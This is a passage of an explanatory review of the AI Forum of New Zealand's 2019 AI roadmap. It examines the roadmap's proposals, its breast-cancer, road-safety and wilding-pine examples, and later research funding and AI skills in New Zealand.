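# "Towards Our Intelligent Future": the AI Forum of New Zealand's 2019 AI roadmap

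## What the 2019 roadmap was and what it proposed

*Towards Our Intelligent Future* is a roadmap for the use of artificial intelligence (AI) in New Zealand, published in September 2019 by the Artificial Intelligence Forum of New Zealand (the AI Forum). The AI Forum is a non-government association of companies, universities, public agencies and others. Much of the roadmap's 160-odd pages is a primer on machine learning and a collection of case studies, and the policy argument is shorter. New Zealand had no national AI strategy, meaning a government plan with aims, policies and usually money attached. The AI Forum thought the country should start applying AI to goals the government had already set instead of waiting for a strategy.

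The AI Forum had published fourteen recommendations in 2018. It "consciously refrained" from adding more in the 2019 roadmap because, it said, New Zealand had barely begun to respond to the first set. The roadmap instead offered five suggestions for starting work immediately.

### Who wrote it and who paid

The AI Forum launched in 2017, just over two years before the roadmap. It grew out of a national working group supported by NZTech, a not-for-profit technology association, according to Infrastructure News. Computerworld listed helping to steer government policy among the Forum's aims at the launch, so a roadmap was within its founding purpose. By September 2019 the Forum had 144 member organisations, including many government departments. Its chair, Stu Christie, wrote that membership had tripled in a year, but this slightly overstates the growth, since its executive director, Ben Reid,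 had counted 58 members in a June 2018 newsletter.

Six principal partners backed the roadmap: the Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment (MBIE), the bank ANZ, the insurer IAG, the telecommunications company Spark, Google and Microsoft. MBIE's chief executive, Carolyn Tremain, wrote in a foreword that she was proud of the ministry's support for the research and looked forward to "the ongoing conversation", but she did not promise money or a national AI strategy.

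The five companies had an obvious interest in more spending on AI, and the roadmap presents all five as examples of its good use. ANZ and Spark have case studies, Google and Microsoft have pages on their social and environmental programmes, and IAG appears in a passage on corporate returns. This is no reason to dismiss the proposals, but the case studies read more like company profiles than evaluations, and many end with the company's web address. Their figures deserve the same caution as figures a company publishes about itself.

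The AI Forum designed and edited the research. Consultants from Adapt Research, Antistatic, Eltanin and Sapere contributed, lawyers from Simpson Grierson and EY Law helped with the legal sections, and the market research firm IDC conducted the case study interviews. Christie said the work took more than nine months. Planning began earlier, and in *AI Forum Working Groups Underway*, Reid (2018) was already looking for partners in September 2018 under the roadmap's eventual title.

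### The fourteen recommendations of 2018

MBIE, ANZ, Google and Microsoft supported both the 2019 roadmap and the AI Forum's first major report, *Shaping a Future New Zealand* (2018). The 2018 report grouped its fourteen recommendations under six themes, with twenty-five more detailed actions beneath them.

| Theme | Recommendations | One of the detailed actions |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy | Develop a coordinated national AI strategy; give AI a strong place in the cybersecurity strategy | Coordinate AI research investment across institutions |
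| Awareness | Advance public understanding of AI | Do more research on AI's effects on the economy and society |
| Adoption | Write best-practice guides; speed up use in large firms; support small and medium firms; support AI startups and exporters | Educate company directors and executives |
| Trusted data | Make more data available and accessible | Investigate data trusts, which are legal structures for sharing data |
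| Talent | Increase the supply of AI talent; encourage a more diverse student body; teach AI in schools | Pilot AI teaching in primary and secondary schools |
| Law, ethics and society | Set up an ethics working group; review employment practices and law; review the most pressing legal questions | Review copyright law where it hinders the use of data |

The AI Forum cared most about the national AI strategy. The roadmap also named who should carry out several of its detailed actions. For example, it said Immigration New Zealand should put AI skills on its long-term shortage list, and a new government Chief Technology Officer should champion AI across the public sector. That post was still empty when the roadmap came out, more than a year after the government had advertised it.

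As an association, the Forum could not do most of this itself, so it organised its members into six groups, one for each theme. In *Six new AI Forum working groups announced*, Reid (2018) invited all members to join one or more of them. The groups held their first summit on 14 September 2018, in rooms that ANZ lent. In *AI*, another of his newsletters, Reid welcomed IAG as a principal research partner for the roadmap and IAG's head of analytics as leader of the adoption group. Academics also joined, and the University of Otago lists its staff on five of the six groups. The roadmap reprints the fourteen recommendations, unchanged, as the groups' agenda for 2018 and 2019.

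Volunteers made more progress on some parts of that agenda than on others. The talent group surveyed organisations that used AI, and the AI Forum reported that these organisations had low diversity in their AI workforce and few plans to train existing staff. The law, ethics and society group wrote a set of principles, which the AI Forum published in March 2020 as *Trustworthy AI in Aotearoa*. The 2018 report had asked the government to review its position on autonomous weapons, and the AI Forum signed an international pledge on the issue on its own initiative.

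The strategy group had the hardest job, since only a government can adopt a government strategy. In January 2019, *No Fate But What We*, an AI Forum paper on policy directions, accepted ministers' statements that they were working on a plan of action. By September, the AI Forum could find no targeted work on such a plan. Its own group had taken some steps towards a draft for discussion, which the roadmap fairly describes as "a largely voluntary effort".

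### The five suggestions

The roadmap's call to action asks New Zealand to do the following.

1. Consider the role of AI in all of the country's priority policy objectives.
2. Put AI in every one of the government's Industry Development Plans for economic growth.
3. Choose, collectively and quickly, a manageable number of flagship projects: high-value uses of AI in fields such as health, transport and the environment.
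4. Invest in those projects through partnerships between government, business, universities and iwi (Māori tribes or nations).
5. Use the projects to build up the country's core AI capabilities, and let that experience inform a strategy, rather than wait for a formal one to emerge complete.

A ministry could satisfy the suggestion to consider AI in every policy goal, or the one to mention it in every industry plan, by writing a single paragraph. The second suggestion at least had a new policy to apply to, because the government had launched an industry policy aimed at agritech, digital technology, forestry and food in July 2019, just as the roadmap went to press. The flagship projects were a more substantial proposal. In *Time for urgency*, the AI Forum's release for the roadmap's launch, Reid named health, conservation and road safety as clear candidates for national investment.

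None of the five suggestions has an owner, a deadline or a sum of money attached. The roadmap leaves the choice of flagship projects to New Zealand, without naming a person or organisation to make it. It also doesn't specify how many projects are manageable or what share the government or iwi should pay. The closest thing to a budget in the call to action and the conclusion is the phrase "relatively modest partnership investments". The call to action appears twice. The first version tells readers to leverage partnerships, while the weaker second version asks them only to "identify mechanisms" for doing so.

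In a newsletter a week after publication, the AI Forum did offer to help form partnerships over the coming year. It also reported that its representatives had just given MPs their first briefing on AI, before a parliamentary select committee. But offering to introduce partners did not make the Forum responsible for what they built. The roadmap is also hard to assess afterwards because nobody was responsible for carrying it out and no deadlines were set. Even if a ministry later did something similar to what the roadmap suggested, it may never have read the suggestion.

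### Goals the government already had

The roadmap's case for not waiting rested on the 2019 Wellbeing Budget. The finance minister, Grant Robertson, presented it that May, with priorities drawn from the Treasury's Living Standards Framework, which measures how well people live by more than gross domestic product. The roadmap's main policy chapter opens with a passage from his speech that lists poor mental health, child poverty, greenhouse gas emissions, low productivity and the gaps in wellbeing separating Māori and Pacific peoples from other ethnic groups.

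A country writing a national AI strategy normally has to decide first what the AI is for, but the New Zealand government had just announced its aims. The AI Forum saw in them a "ready made framework" for directing AI policy and investment. The roadmap adds the United Nations' 17 Sustainable Development Goals as a second set of targets, partly because solutions to global problems might sell abroad.

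The roadmap's suggestion to "consider" AI for every objective is a sensible way to work around the lack of a strategy, but it leaves others to work out whether AI is better than the alternatives. For example, the Wellbeing Budget made child poverty a priority but gave planners no way to judge whether AI would reduce it more effectively than higher benefits or cheaper housing.

### How the framework works

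The roadmap uses a four-layer diagram to get from a goal to a project. The top layer holds social and economic objectives that the country has already adopted, such as adapting to climate change, fewer road deaths, less child poverty and faster productivity growth. The second layer holds solutions that AI makes possible. The third is the AI itself, which the AI Forum pictured as national-scale systems drawing on New Zealand's talent, data and research. The bottom layer holds what the AI Forum called the foundations, five things AI depends on: investment, skills and talent, research, trusted and available data, and ethical principles and regulation.

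A planner works from the top down. If the objective is fewer road deaths, the solutions might include variable speed limits and early warnings. The AI would be a national model that predicts accidents, and the foundations would include crash and weather records and people who understand both AI and transport.

Pull-through is the idea that funding the upper layers will enlarge the bottom one. An agency that commissions an accident model has to find data scientists, link its records and decide who may see them. The next project can then use the same people, data and rules. On this view, a small country can build its foundations through specific projects rather than building them first and hoping that uses appear.

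The roadmap includes a case study of the Accident Compensation Corporation (ACC), the public body that covers injuries from accidents. ACC handles over two million claims a year. It built statistical models that approve straightforward claims automatically, which left staff to review about 14 percent. The AI Forum suggested that this kind of experience could provide a foundation in data science for other agencies.

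But ACC already held the twelve million claims on which it trained its models. The roadmap's own health and transport examples also rely on foundations that would have to exist before anyone could build the system, and it concludes that the five foundations "must all be grown together". If a project cannot start without linked data, skilled people and settled rules, demand for the project will not produce them in time. Relying on demand from projects looks most plausible where the foundations are half built and somebody needs a reason to finish them. Where they are missing, the country still needs the slow public spending on skills, research and data that a national AI strategy usually brings.

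The diagram places te ao Māori, the Māori worldview, alongside the stack rather than within it as a layer or foundation, which implies that it should inform every step. In the text, the AI Forum asked for Māori to take part in any decisions on AI policy and regulation, in keeping with the Treaty of Waitangi, the 1840 agreement between the British Crown and Māori chiefs. The Forum had also adopted a Māori name, Te Kāhui Atamai Iahiko o Aotearoa. The Māori language had no existing term for AI, so the name uses *atamai iahiko*, which means roughly "electrical intelligence". In the three worked examples, the label te ao Māori appears beside each diagram and iwi appear as possible investors in two, but the roadmap does not explain what a Māori worldview would change about a road safety model or a cancer screening programme.

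### The policy map

The roadmap also contains a policy map, a chart of the areas of government that AI affects. The map's structure comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of 36 mostly wealthy countries. In May 2019 the OECD adopted principles for trustworthy AI and five recommendations to governments. These were to encourage investment in AI research and development, foster the infrastructure and data sharing that AI needs, create a policy environment for trustworthy AI, equip people with skills and support workers through the change, and cooperate across borders.

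The AI Forum arranged ten headings and dozens of topics under those five. They include topics that would appear on any country's list, such as venture capital, privacy, immigration and AI in schools, as well as local ones such as the Treaty of Waitangi and Māori data sovereignty, the right of Māori to govern and control Māori data. Compiling the map led the AI Forum to conclude that AI affects nearly every government portfolio, so responsibility for it would end up scattered through the public service.

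The AI Forum presented the map as a practical tool in a release where Reid called it "an open source template" for anyone to revise and use. It is really an index, with entries such as "Surveillance" and "retirement fund investment" but no position on either. The page of risks that follows the map is more pointed. It lists what New Zealand might suffer without policies on eight matters, including biased algorithms, AI-driven cyberattacks and dependence on foreign systems that somebody could switch off in a conflict. The eighth is the lack of a coordinated strategy, which the AI Forum thought could leave the country behind economically. The section headed "New Zealand Shouldn't Wait for an AI Strategy" begins on the same page. The two are just about compatible, because the AI Forum still wanted a strategy but had stopped expecting one soon.

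### Narrow and general AI

All of this concerned narrow AI, meaning systems that do one kind of task, such as recognising objects in photographs or translating text. The 2018 report had the same limit. According to the AI Forum, every existing system was narrow, and artificial general intelligence, a machine able to perform any intellectual task that a person can, belonged for the moment to "the world of science fiction". The roadmap cites a 2013 survey in which the median AI expert gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence by about 2040 to 2050, but warns that others had questioned the survey. In a note in its references, the roadmap dismisses public warnings by Elon Musk and others as invoking a "phantom superintelligence".

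The policy map nevertheless lists general AI under long-term foresight, next to brain-computer interfaces and "sentient rights". So the AI Forum thought governments should monitor the subject, though it gave no reason to do so in any of its five suggestions. By late 2026, a single general-purpose model could translate a document, complete a day's worth of a skilled programmer's work and prove mathematical theorems that had gone unproved for decades. The phrase "one narrow task" no longer described the AI that New Zealanders were using.

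## Three proposed projects: breast cancer, road deaths and wilding pines

The AI Forum applied its four-layer framework to one example each from health, transport and conservation. These are the closest the roadmap comes to proposing actual projects. In each example, agencies would pool data they already held, build one national model from it and put the model to several uses. (Dollar amounts are in New Zealand dollars unless marked otherwise.)

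| | Breast cancer | Road deaths | Wilding pines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Fewer deaths from the disease | Fewer deaths in crashes | Control and finally eradicate invasive conifers |
| Data | GP and hospital records, scans, cancer and death registers, genomes | Crash, road, vehicle, driver and emergency service records; weather | Satellite and aerial photographs, weather, tree growth models, forest maps |
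| National model | Predicts each woman's risk | Predicts where and when crashes are likely | A "digital twin", or constantly updated computer copy, of the infestation |
| Uses | Screening matched to risk, help with diagnosis, personalised treatment | Warnings to drivers, variable speed limits, better placed ambulances | Finding young trees, predicting spread, removal by drones |
| Claimed yearly gain | 60 lives and $12.6 million | 64 lives, 7,200 injuries and over $800 million | "A big proportion" of $27 million |

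A minister reading the roadmap would most likely remember the gains in the bottom row, which are also the weakest part of the examples.

### Breast cancer

Breast cancer was killing more than 600 New Zealand women and costing over $126 million a year. The AI Forum reported that better screening had cut deaths by 27 percent over 20 years, and supposed that AI might improve screening "by even 10%". Ten percent of the annual figures is about 60 deaths and $12.6 million.

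But making screening 10 percent more effective would cut deaths by less than 10 percent, because screening can only save women who attend, whose cancer shows on a mammogram and whose treatment works better for starting early. The national programme, BreastScreen Aotearoa, covered ages 45 to 69 at the time, which excluded many of the 600 who died each year. The AI Forum's own 27 percent figure can be used to make a rough estimate. If 600 deaths remained after a 27 percent cut, there would otherwise have been about 820, so better screening was preventing about 220 a year. Making it 10 percent more effective would prevent another 22, about a third of the number claimed.

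For comparison, the government is now extending free screening to age 74. In *Extending the age for free breast screening to save lives*, Health New Zealand expects up to 54,000 more women to be screened each year. About 60 of them would have an invasive cancer found earlier, a much more modest claim than 60 lives saved.

The $12.6 million has the same problem, because a cancer found early still needs treatment. The AI Forum also said the programme "could pay for itself" without estimating what it would cost to link the records, sequence genomes or run the model. *Cost Effectiveness Analysis of an AI-Assisted Breast Cancer Screening Programme in Singapore* (Wang, 2026) included costs in a simulation of 10,000 women over 50 years. Pairing one radiologist with AI, instead of using two radiologists, saved US$316,090 out of US$19.18 million and slightly improved the women's health. Using AI alone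 improved health more but cost more than using two radiologists. AI-assisted reading may well pay for itself, though the saving in Wang's simulation was under 2 percent.

Evidence that AI helps to read mammograms is much stronger now than it was in 2019. *AI-supported breast screening improves cancer detection rate* (Burge, 2026) reports on a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 100,000 women to screening with or without AI. Radiologists using AI found more cancers, and the women they screened were 12 percent less likely to be diagnosed with breast cancer in the following years, which suggests that screening with AI had missed fewer dangerous tumours. The 12 percent figure is a difference in diagnoses and can't be converted directly into a reduction in deaths. England began a larger trial in November 2026, with nearly 700,000 women and a budget of £10 million, according to CNA's *England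 launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

New Zealand moved later, when Health New Zealand asked suppliers in February 2026 what AI tools they could offer. *BreastScreen Aotearoa seeks AI solutions to address workforce pressures* (McBeth, 2026) attributes the request to a critical shortage of breast radiologists. Two radiologists read every mammogram independently, partly because individual readers vary. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre put false-positive rates at roughly 3 percent to more than 15 percent. In May, *AI use in reading breast cancer scans on way* (Green, 2026) reported that the government wants AI to do one of the two reads from early 2027.

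The tender that followed is worth $4.4 million over three years. *Health NZ to invest $4.4M in AI solutions for breast screening* (McBeth, 2026) describes three phases.

1. Health New Zealand tests the AI on old mammograms whose outcomes it knows, including sets from Māori, Pacific and Asian women, and then against radiologists on new ones. This was due to start in July 2026.
2. It connects the AI to the existing screening systems.
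3. It supports the AI in use at the programme's eight lead providers.

There is no public sign that Health New Zealand had chosen a supplier by early December. The latest official statement on screening, the New Zealand Government's *Free breast screening extends to women aged 71 from today* (2026), covers new mobile units and clinics but does not mention AI.

The tender covers only one of the uses in the AI Forum's diagram, help with diagnosis. The main part of the 2019 proposal was the national risk model, which would allow more frequent screening for high-risk women and less frequent screening for very low-risk women. Health New Zealand asked suppliers about risk prediction in February, but only to support "future tailored screening approaches". A patient advocate, Sowerby (2026), in *A second set of eyes for BreastScreen Aotearoa*, likewise sees AI reading as a step towards more personalised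 care. The tender would also do little to develop local AI skills and data. Health New Zealand wants a finished product, and it requires suppliers to lock their models so that the models cannot learn from New Zealand scans while in use.

Neither McBeth nor Green mentions the roadmap, and the radiologist shortage is enough to explain the tender. The official reasoning is closer to *Artificial Intelligence for Health in New Zealand*, a report the AI Forum published on 21 October 2019, six weeks after the roadmap. The AI Forum's summary of the report starts from a strained health workforce, rising costs and limited access to care. That was a better argument for AI in screening than the 60 lives, but there is no evidence that Health New Zealand took it from the report.

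### Road deaths

The transport example relies on one US figure. The AI Forum wrote that AI had improved safety on Nevada highways "by up to 17%". Its source was a 2018 Associated Press story, *Artificial intelligence improves highway safety in Las Vegas*, which gives 17 percent for a stretch of one highway. The Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Las Vegas uses artificial intelligence to reduce I-15 crashes* identifies that stretch as northbound Interstate 15 between Charleston Boulevard and Russell Road.

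During the year-long pilot, software from Waycare, an Israeli startup, combined data from vehicles, cameras and road sensors to predict where crashes were likely. Traffic managers then put warnings on electronic message boards, and the highway patrol parked where drivers could see its cars. Where they did this, 91 percent of drivers travelling above 65 miles per hour slowed to below that speed, according to the AASHTO Journal's *Predictive Technology Helps Reduce Crashes on I-15 Corridor in Las Vegas*.

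It is hard to know how much of this to credit to the AI, since a visible patrol car slows traffic however the police chose the spot. The US Department of Transportation's *AI-based Traffic Management Pilot Program Implemented Near Las Vegas* (2020) describes a before-and-after comparison and mentions no similar road without the system. It also says the targeted places had higher than average crash rates. Crashes at such places often fall the next year anyway, because an unusually bad year is partly bad luck. The 17 percent is for primary crashes, those not caused by an earlier crash, and doesn't measure deaths or injuries.

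The partners later extended the scheme to more of Interstate 15 and to US 95. Roads & Bridges' *Southern Nevada collaboration leverages predictive AI to reduce speeds, crashes* reports an 18 percent reduction in primary crashes there and a benefit of more than US$3 million. A second result of similar size makes chance a less likely explanation, but it doesn't show how much of the reduction came from the software and how much from the police cars.

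The AI Forum calculated its national figures by taking 17 percent of New Zealand's road deaths, injuries and social costs in 2017. But the Nevada agencies mostly worked by slowing drivers down, and the AI Forum noted just before its calculation that driving too fast for the conditions accounted for 32 percent of accidents. If it had applied the 17 percent only to those accidents, and if deaths, injuries and costs all followed the same share, the gains would have been two thirds smaller.

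| | 2017 total | 17% of all crashes | 17% of the speed-related 32% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 378 | 64 | 21 |
| Injuries | 42,398 | 7,208 | 2,306 |
| Social cost | $4.8 billion | $816 million | $261 million |

Even the last column is probably too high for injuries and costs, because the 32 percent seems to cover only fatal crashes. Figure.NZ's *Factors contributing to crashes that resulted in deaths in New Zealand* gives the same share for fatal crashes in 2015, while Boyce's *Managing speed on NZ roads* gives speed's share of all crashes in 2017 as 18 percent. Whangarei District Council's *Speed is the biggest road safety issue in New Zealand* puts the social cost of crashes involving excessive speed at $879 million a year, and 17 percent of that is about $150 million.

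Warnings and patrols might also prevent some crashes unrelated to speed, so 21 lives is not a strict upper limit. But any national figure depends on the Nevada effect holding on every New Zealand road, including country roads with no message boards and few police. The AI Forum suggested reaching drivers through an app or in-car device, which the Las Vegas results do not cover.

The government also would not get the $800 million back as money it could spend on safety projects. The Ministry of Transport's *Overview of road safety in New Zealand* values each death at $4.7 million, based on what New Zealanders would pay for safety improvements that prevent one. This is a reasonable way to compare safety projects.

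New Zealand's transport agencies use data to find dangerous roads. NZTA's *Crash Analysis System (CAS)* describes the national crash database, which the agency uses to identify high-risk locations. Abley's *A longstanding collaborative road safety partnership* is a consultancy's account of combining crash, traffic, road and land-use data to plan safety programmes. VivaCity's *Development of Near Miss Technology in New Zealand* describes a study of near misses that NZTA's innovation fund paid for. The Ministry of Transport's *Road Safety Objectives* (2026) records that risk maps for motorcycling have been published.

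These projects help planners decide which roads to fix. The AI Forum wanted a model that would use live conditions to warn drivers the same day, and there is no public sign that anyone in New Zealand has built a national one.

### Wilding pines

Wilding pines are unwanted conifers that have spread by seed, especially into the high country. They threaten native species, farming and landscapes. The AI Forum reported that they covered more than 1.8 million hectares, were spreading at about 5 percent a year and would cover a fifth of the country within 20 years if nobody stopped them. Those figures are roughly consistent, since 1.8 million hectares growing at 5 percent a year becomes about 4.8 million in 20 years, or about 18 percent of New Zealand.

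The spending figure is less reliable. The AI Forum put it at $27 million a year, citing the Department of Conservation's *Wilding pines control work nears million hectare mark* (2017). In that release, the conservation minister said the government had added $16 million over four years to the $11 million it already spent each year, which comes to about $15 million a year. The AI Forum seems to have added the four-year sum to the one-year sum. For 2019, Biosecurity New Zealand's *Wilding conifers* lists a further $21 million over two years, which would have brought actual spending closer to $27 million, but the roadmap doesn't mention this money.

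The AI Forum said that better precision and automation would save "a big proportion" of the money, but it did not calculate the saving. The same release included figures that could have supported a good argument. Removing seedlings before they produced seed cost less than $10 a hectare, while removing mature trees could cost over $10,000. A system that reliably found young trees could therefore save a great deal, even if people still did every later step by hand. The AI Forum also imagined autonomous drones removing the trees, for which it said the country would need new rules on free-flying drones and robot safety.

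Of the roadmap's examples, detecting young trees has come closest to later practice. Greene and colleagues (2020) studied the problem in dry grassland for the Department of Conservation in *Use of aerial remote sensing to detect pre-coning wilding conifers*. Another project for the department reached 85 percent accuracy in alpine grassland, according to its developer, FrontierSI. The national control programme then ran a year-long pilot of a system from Orbica, a Christchurch company. ChristchurchNZ's *Christchurch Company Brings Artificial Intelligence to Wilding Conifer Control* says the system can detect trees with a canopy only 50 centimetres wide. By 2023, researchers at a government institute were making prototype national maps, according to Manaaki Whenua – Landcare Research's *Harnessing deep learning in the war against pests*.

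Progress has depended on training data and money. The slides for *Detecting Pre-coning Wilding Conifers in New Zealand* describe a 330-hectare test, then work on areas of more than 11,500 and 16,800 hectares. The methods worked where there were enough training examples, but the slides end with a complaint about "yet another funding crunch".

In October 2025 the National Wilding Conifer Control Programme's *Updating the national picture for wildings* announced work on a new national map, the first since 2018. It will combine records from the programme's partners with automated detection from aerial or satellite images, and the team wants to be able to repeat the mapping every two to five years. The map resembles the AI Forum's digital twin, but without the real-time updates. The announcement does not credit the roadmap, and foresters had practical reasons to want a new map. According to Environment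 Canterbury's *Canterbury wilding pine control update*, contractors had treated about 70 percent of a known infestation of over 3 million hectares at least once by 2023, so the 2018 map was badly out of date.

### Flagship projects and partnership money

Work in these three fields has come about differently from the flagship projects the AI Forum suggested. Health New Zealand is buying AI to relieve a staff shortage, NZTA used its own innovation fund, and Biosecurity New Zealand is paying for the wilding map. The accounts of this work don't describe a national choice of flagship projects or a joint AI fund.

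A partnership much like the one the AI Forum proposed was already working to control wilding pines. The national wilding programme had started in 2016, and the Department of Conservation listed iwi groups, councils, forestry and farming industries, landowners and researchers among those carrying it out. Landholders in Canterbury are expected to pay 20 percent of the cost of ground control. The AI Forum took its wilding figures from the release that describes this partnership, but in its example it named government, the private sector and iwi as investors without mentioning that they were already working together.

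## Research, skills and business adoption since 2019

Each of the example projects would have needed researchers to develop a model, skilled people to run it and an organisation ready to use it. In 2019 the AI Forum thought New Zealand was short of all three. The government has since put more money into research, and AI has become common in business, but it is harder to tell how far the skills shortage has eased.

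### Research money in 2019

Most AI researchers relied on general science funds. The roadmap lists 24 AI-related projects sharing $12.2 million from the Marsden Fund, which pays for research with no immediate use. It also lists about $37 million of work under other MBIE funds, on subjects such as weather forecasting and killing weeds with lasers. Investors put $876 million into technology businesses in 2017, but only a tiny fraction reached AI, according to an AI Forum release published by Scoop, *NZ AI ready but facing investment, talent and data barriers* (2019).

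The release compared New Zealand with Quebec, which had pledged the equivalent of NZ$114 million to AI research for a population of 8.4 million, or a little under $14 per person. New Zealand was already planning to spend $49 million on data science, or about $10 per person, so it was behind Quebec, but the gap was proportionally smaller per person than in total.

The $49 million was slow to arrive. In its science investment plan for 2017 to 2024, the government had promised only to "consider" a national platform for big data. A funding round in 2018 failed, and MBIE called for proposals again in 2019. Computerworld New Zealand's *Government to give data science a $49m boost* reports that the fund would support up to four programmes over seven years, each receiving $1 million to $3 million a year. Each team had to bring several disciplines together around a practical use. This requirement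 closely resembles the AI Forum's idea of pull-through, but MBIE had written it into the fund before the roadmap came out.

The AI Forum also complained about research careers. Two academics said that funding was ad hoc and that postdoctoral researchers struggled to find secure jobs. Universities competed for grants, and junior staff could lose their positions when a bid failed. The roadmap suggests that the country could "simply distribute the funding across all AI researchers". But splitting the $49 million equally among the roughly 85 academics it counts in AI and related fields would have given each about $82,000 a year. Employers were offering AI scientists $110,000 to $130,000, so few of the academics could have hired anyone with their share. The roadmap's other model, the Alan Turing Institute in Britain, was more promising, because a shared institute can employ people for longer than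 one grant lasts.

### Who received the $49 million

The science minister, Megan Woods, announced four winners in October 2019, about seven weeks after the roadmap was published. Scoop's *Government invests in Te Reo, environmental data research* describes the money as the Strategic Science Investment Fund's first dedicated funding for data science. MBIE had planned to assess the bids in July and August, so the roadmap can't have prompted the funding and probably didn't affect which bids won.

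Victoria University of Wellington's *Developing zero-carbon aquaculture through data science* (2019) gives its team's share as $13 million. Bushell-Embling's *NZ provides $12m for environmental analytics project* (2019) also gives $13 million for Waikato, and University of Auckland's *Major funding boost for data science* (2019) gives $10 million for Auckland. That leaves about $13 million for Te Hiku Media, a Māori media organisation. The teams reported the results in the table themselves, in the yearly updates in MBIE's *Data Science platform*.

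| Leader | Purpose | Share | Some reported results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victoria University of Wellington | Help fish and mussel farms manage disease, yields and a changing climate | $13 million | 59 papers in 2021/22 and 34 in 2023/24; online tools for the industry |
| University of Waikato | Analyse environmental data as it arrives | $13 million | A live archive of rain radar; CapyMOA, a software library for data streams |
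| University of Auckland | Make data science more transparent and easier to check | $10 million | A tool that tests claims against scientific papers; a genetic model of the hihi, a threatened bird |
| Te Hiku Media | Speech and language tools for te reo Māori and other small languages | About $13 million | A pronunciation app; a model that transcribes both te reo Māori and New Zealand English |

Many of the updates count papers, talks and workshops, which show that the teams were active but don't show practical results, such as a mussel farm producing more mussels. Te Hiku Media made the more testable claim that its 2023 transcription model was at least 50 percent more accurate in both languages than models from companies such as Meta and OpenAI. This presumably means that it made far fewer errors. It can't mean 50 percent more correct words, at least in English, because the big companies'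 models already transcribed most English words correctly. The comparison is also old by AI standards, since it was with models from early 2023.

Te Hiku Media is still the best example of what the AI Forum had in mind. The roadmap had already praised the organisation's work on speech recognition and quoted a warning that such tools lacked te reo Māori. With the grant, Te Hiku Media hired data scientists and engineers and installed one of the country's fastest AI servers in Kaitāia, a small town in the far north. Working towards a practical goal therefore brought in some talent and infrastructure, though it took seven years of public money.

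The grants made research careers more secure for a while. Auckland promised to spend most of its budget on training doctoral and postdoctoral researchers, and seven years is long for a research contract. But all four programmes end in 2027, and their junior staff will then face much the same problem the two academics described.

### The New Zealand Institute for Advanced Technology

In July 2025, the government made its next large commitment, a new public research body called the New Zealand Institute for Advanced Technology (NZIAT). MBIE's *NZ Institute for Advanced Technology details announced* gives its budget as just over $231 million over four years, for fields that include AI, quantum computing and synthetic biology. The AI part is a national research platform worth up to $70 million over seven years. MBIE's *New Zealand Institute for Advanced Technology* describes the aim as a "centre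 of gravity" for AI research that leads to commercial products.

The platform would receive $10 million a year, about 40 percent more than the data science programmes do, before adjusting for inflation. But those programmes end in 2027, and unless the government renews them, the platform's funding will mostly replace theirs, and the lasting increase will be about $3 million a year.

MBIE's *Call for Proposals for the Artificial Intelligence Research Platform* sets out the two-phase contest that NZIAT chose. Around five teams would win up to $250,000 each to develop a full proposal, then compete for the $70 million. NZIAT intended to fund only one, but it reserved the right to fund several or none. The country's largest fund for AI research therefore uses the winner-takes-all method that the AI Forum had criticised in 2019. A single winner could still offer its staff seven years of steady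 work, but the other teams would get nothing further.

Five teams were shortlisted for the AI Research Platform in December 2025, and MBIE's *Concepts selected for AI Research Platform* (2025) gave July 2026 as the expected start date. One bid, led by the Bioeconomy Science Institute, would apply AI to farming, aquaculture and forestry, according to AgScience's *Concepts selected for AI Research Platform*. Waikato and Canterbury were still preparing their bid, "Outdoor AI", at the end of March 2026. It would also serve farming and related industries, according to University of Waikato's *Waikato-Canterbury team pitches to transform New Zealand's primary industries with AI* (2026). The roadmap had identified agriculture as a field where New Zealand had unusual data and expertise, though the country's exports probably made it an obvious choice.

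The New Zealand Institute for Advanced Technology (NZIAT) opened in Auckland on 21 August 2026. By then it had committed $71 million to research on magnets and materials, but it was only "progressing work" on AI, according to the New Zealand Government's *New Zealand Institute for Advanced Technology launches in Auckland* (2026). The release did not name a winner for the AI platform, which was supposed to have started a month earlier.

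MBIE says the Prime Minister's science advisory council endorsed the AI platform, but MBIE's account doesn't mention the roadmap. The government has also agreed to fund joint research with Singapore. AgScience's *New $24m Govt investment is aimed at driving AI and biotech innovation* describes seven projects over three years, but the $24 million is for biotechnology for food as well as AI tools for healthy ageing.

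### How short of skills was New Zealand?

"Towards Our Intelligent Future" cites a 2019 global survey that found 124 people in New Zealand who listed AI or machine learning skills on LinkedIn. Only five New Zealanders had presented at any of 21 leading AI conferences.

The AI Forum called the survey's method "coarse" because it relied on what people wrote about themselves and missed anyone without a LinkedIn profile. In China, conference presenters outnumbered the LinkedIn profiles, which suggests that the survey missed many experts there. The AI Forum counted 85 academics, leaving out everyone in business and everyone below the rank of lecturer, which also made the survey's figure of 124 look too low.

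Even if the figure were right, it would not show that New Zealand was unusually short of AI talent. The survey found 36,500 such people worldwide, so New Zealand had about 0.34 percent of them with about 0.06 percent of the world's population. LinkedIn's greater popularity in rich English-speaking countries explains some of the difference.

Employers provided better evidence, but there were very few of them. The roadmap cites a recent employer survey, "publication pending", for its finding that AI teams included few women, Māori or Pasifika (people of Pacific Island descent). A few pages earlier, it says that the working group on talent had not completed a formal survey. Both passages almost certainly refer to the interviews in AI Forum New Zealand's *Working Group 5* (2019), published on 8 October. The talent working group conducted those interviews in mid-2019 and reported the same gaps.

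The group interviewed eight organisations and one recruitment company. Some of the organisations were public, so the summary's description, a "non-random interview survey of nine firms", is not quite accurate. The group asked mostly open questions and ranked the themes by its own judgement. Nine interviews are enough to learn what kinds of problems employers have, but not to establish how many women or Māori work in AI across the country. The roadmap also describes the results a little too favourably, reporting "relatively good" ethnic diversity in general when the survey found some, but limited, ethnic diversity.

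More than two thirds of the organisations needed more AI staff for work already under way. Many were happy with the graduates coming out of New Zealand universities, but they couldn't find senior people, who mostly lived overseas and could earn more there. One large government department had enough staff. A recruiter said candidates were easy to find but hard to persuade to take a job.

The AI Forum accepted that New Zealand might need overseas talent in the short term but doubted that immigration could work in the long term, because every other country wanted the same people. That doubt was reasonable, but the employers interviewed were more likely to fill senior jobs from abroad, and several complained about visa delays. A school course takes a decade or more to produce a senior AI scientist, so faster visas would have helped with the shortage these employers described sooner than any change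 to education.

Experienced staff still seem to be scarce. Mitchell (2026), in *Ponteva merger targets New Zealand AI skills shortage*, reports this shortage and says that many organisations using AI have not moved beyond early deployments. This view comes from Ponteva, a software company that sells help with moving past that stage, so it is weak evidence of how large the shortage is.

### Schools and public courses

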